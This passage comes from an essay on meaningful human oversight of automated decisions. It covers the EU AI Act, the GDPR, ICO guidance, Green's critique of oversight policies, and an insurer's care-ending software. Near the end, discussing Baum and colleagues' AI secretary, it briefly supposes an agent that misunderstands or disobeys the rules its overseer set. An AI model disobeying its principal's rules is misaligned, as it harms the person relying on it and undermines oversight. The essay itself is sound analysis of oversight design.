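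Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. The article singles out automation bias from many psychological problems and doesn't mention the system's inputs. Each measure applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so courts will have to decide case by case what effective oversight means. For the insurer's reviewer, the important question is whether the power to override one output is enough when the payments system brings about the same result. A court could reasonably decide that it isn't, because the article's purpose is to reduce risk, but the list of measures doesn't settle the question.

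Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that machines make alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 2017 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". An organisation therefore can't avoid the restriction by hiring someone to approve every output.

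If a court found that the insurer's reviewer had only a token role, the insurer would need one of the article's exceptions: a law permitting the decision, the patient's explicit consent, or a contract that makes the automated decision necessary. If it relied on consent or a contract, it would have to let the patient ask for human intervention, give his point of view and contest the result. Because the decision uses health data, the insurer would also need either his explicit consent or a substantial public interest to justify it.

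In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if the nursing agency stops visits on the software's predicted date whatever the reviewer answers, the prediction looks like the decision, and her review comes at the wrong step.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over its automated suspension of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. The case concerned review that was missing or inadequate, so it doesn't show how a regulator would treat a reviewer who reads every file but whose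 refusals have no effect.

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations that provide safeguards may now let machines make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the country's data protection regulator, explains when a human's involvement is meaningful enough for a decision not to count as solely automated. The person should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have suitable training and consider the relevant data. The organisation should record what the person did, and occasionally checking a few cases isn't sufficient.

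Under these criteria, the insurer's old office would fail even if the reviewer studied every page, because she could not influence the outcome. A reviewer whose veto works but who wrongly thinks it doesn't is a harder case, because she has the authority and has read the notes, and the draft has no criterion for what she believes her answer will do. Training her to understand the system might cover this if the insurer took "system" to include what happens after she presses the button.

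In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Whether to keep the human check at all

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that these policies make matters worse in two ways. They reassure people that a flawed algorithm is safe because a human can correct it, though most research finds that people are bad at correcting algorithms. They also shift the blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

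Part of this objection concerns people whose refusals already take effect. Green cites studies in which people made algorithms' decisions less accurate by overriding them, and in which judges departed from risk assessments in harsher and racially biased ways. Raising Δ would make those mistakes matter more. He also criticises official guidance that treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. An insurer could satisfy such a test by telling reviewers to refuse one file in ten, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

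Defenders of human approval can point out that the nurse's notes mention the wound, which gives the reviewer information the software lacks and a good reason to read the file. But if the software ignores open wounds in every case, Green's remedy of correcting it or ending its use is better. A rule that prevents the software from proposing to end care while the latest report mentions an open wound would protect patients even when the reviewer is tired.

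Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and get public approval before it begins. Developers would test the arrangement first on members of the public, then on the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterward. He would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. Ending a patient's care seems to need discretion, so people would make the insurer's decisions, with or without some help from software that has proved useful.

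Even a weak check can be worth keeping. Suppose a reviewer catches only 15% of mistakes, but her refusals take effect. If 200 of every 1,000 proposals are mistakes, she protects 30 patients from a harm of 10,000 each, and the reading takes about 42 days. The argument for removing her is much stronger if her refusals have no effect and the insurer won't or can't change that, or if the machine acts too fast for anyone to follow. She then protects nobody, and her signature makes it harder for a patient's family to see who decided.

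For fast-moving agents, Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human's work to before and after the machine acts. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so the head sets rules and priorities in advance, including when it must stop and ask her. She later inspects what it did and revises the rules. This can fail if she leaves out a rule, if the agent misunderstands or disobeys one, or if she never looks at the records. Later inspection also does little for someone already harmed by a message, so the most damaging and irreversible actions should still wait for her approval.

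If the insurer removed a check that never worked, it could no longer tell a patient that a clinician had approved the end of his care. In the EU, it would need a lawful basis for letting software decide. If that basis were a contract or the patient's consent, the insurer would have to let him reach a person who could change the result. If it could not meet these requirements, it would have to make the reviewer's refusals take effect or stop using the software.
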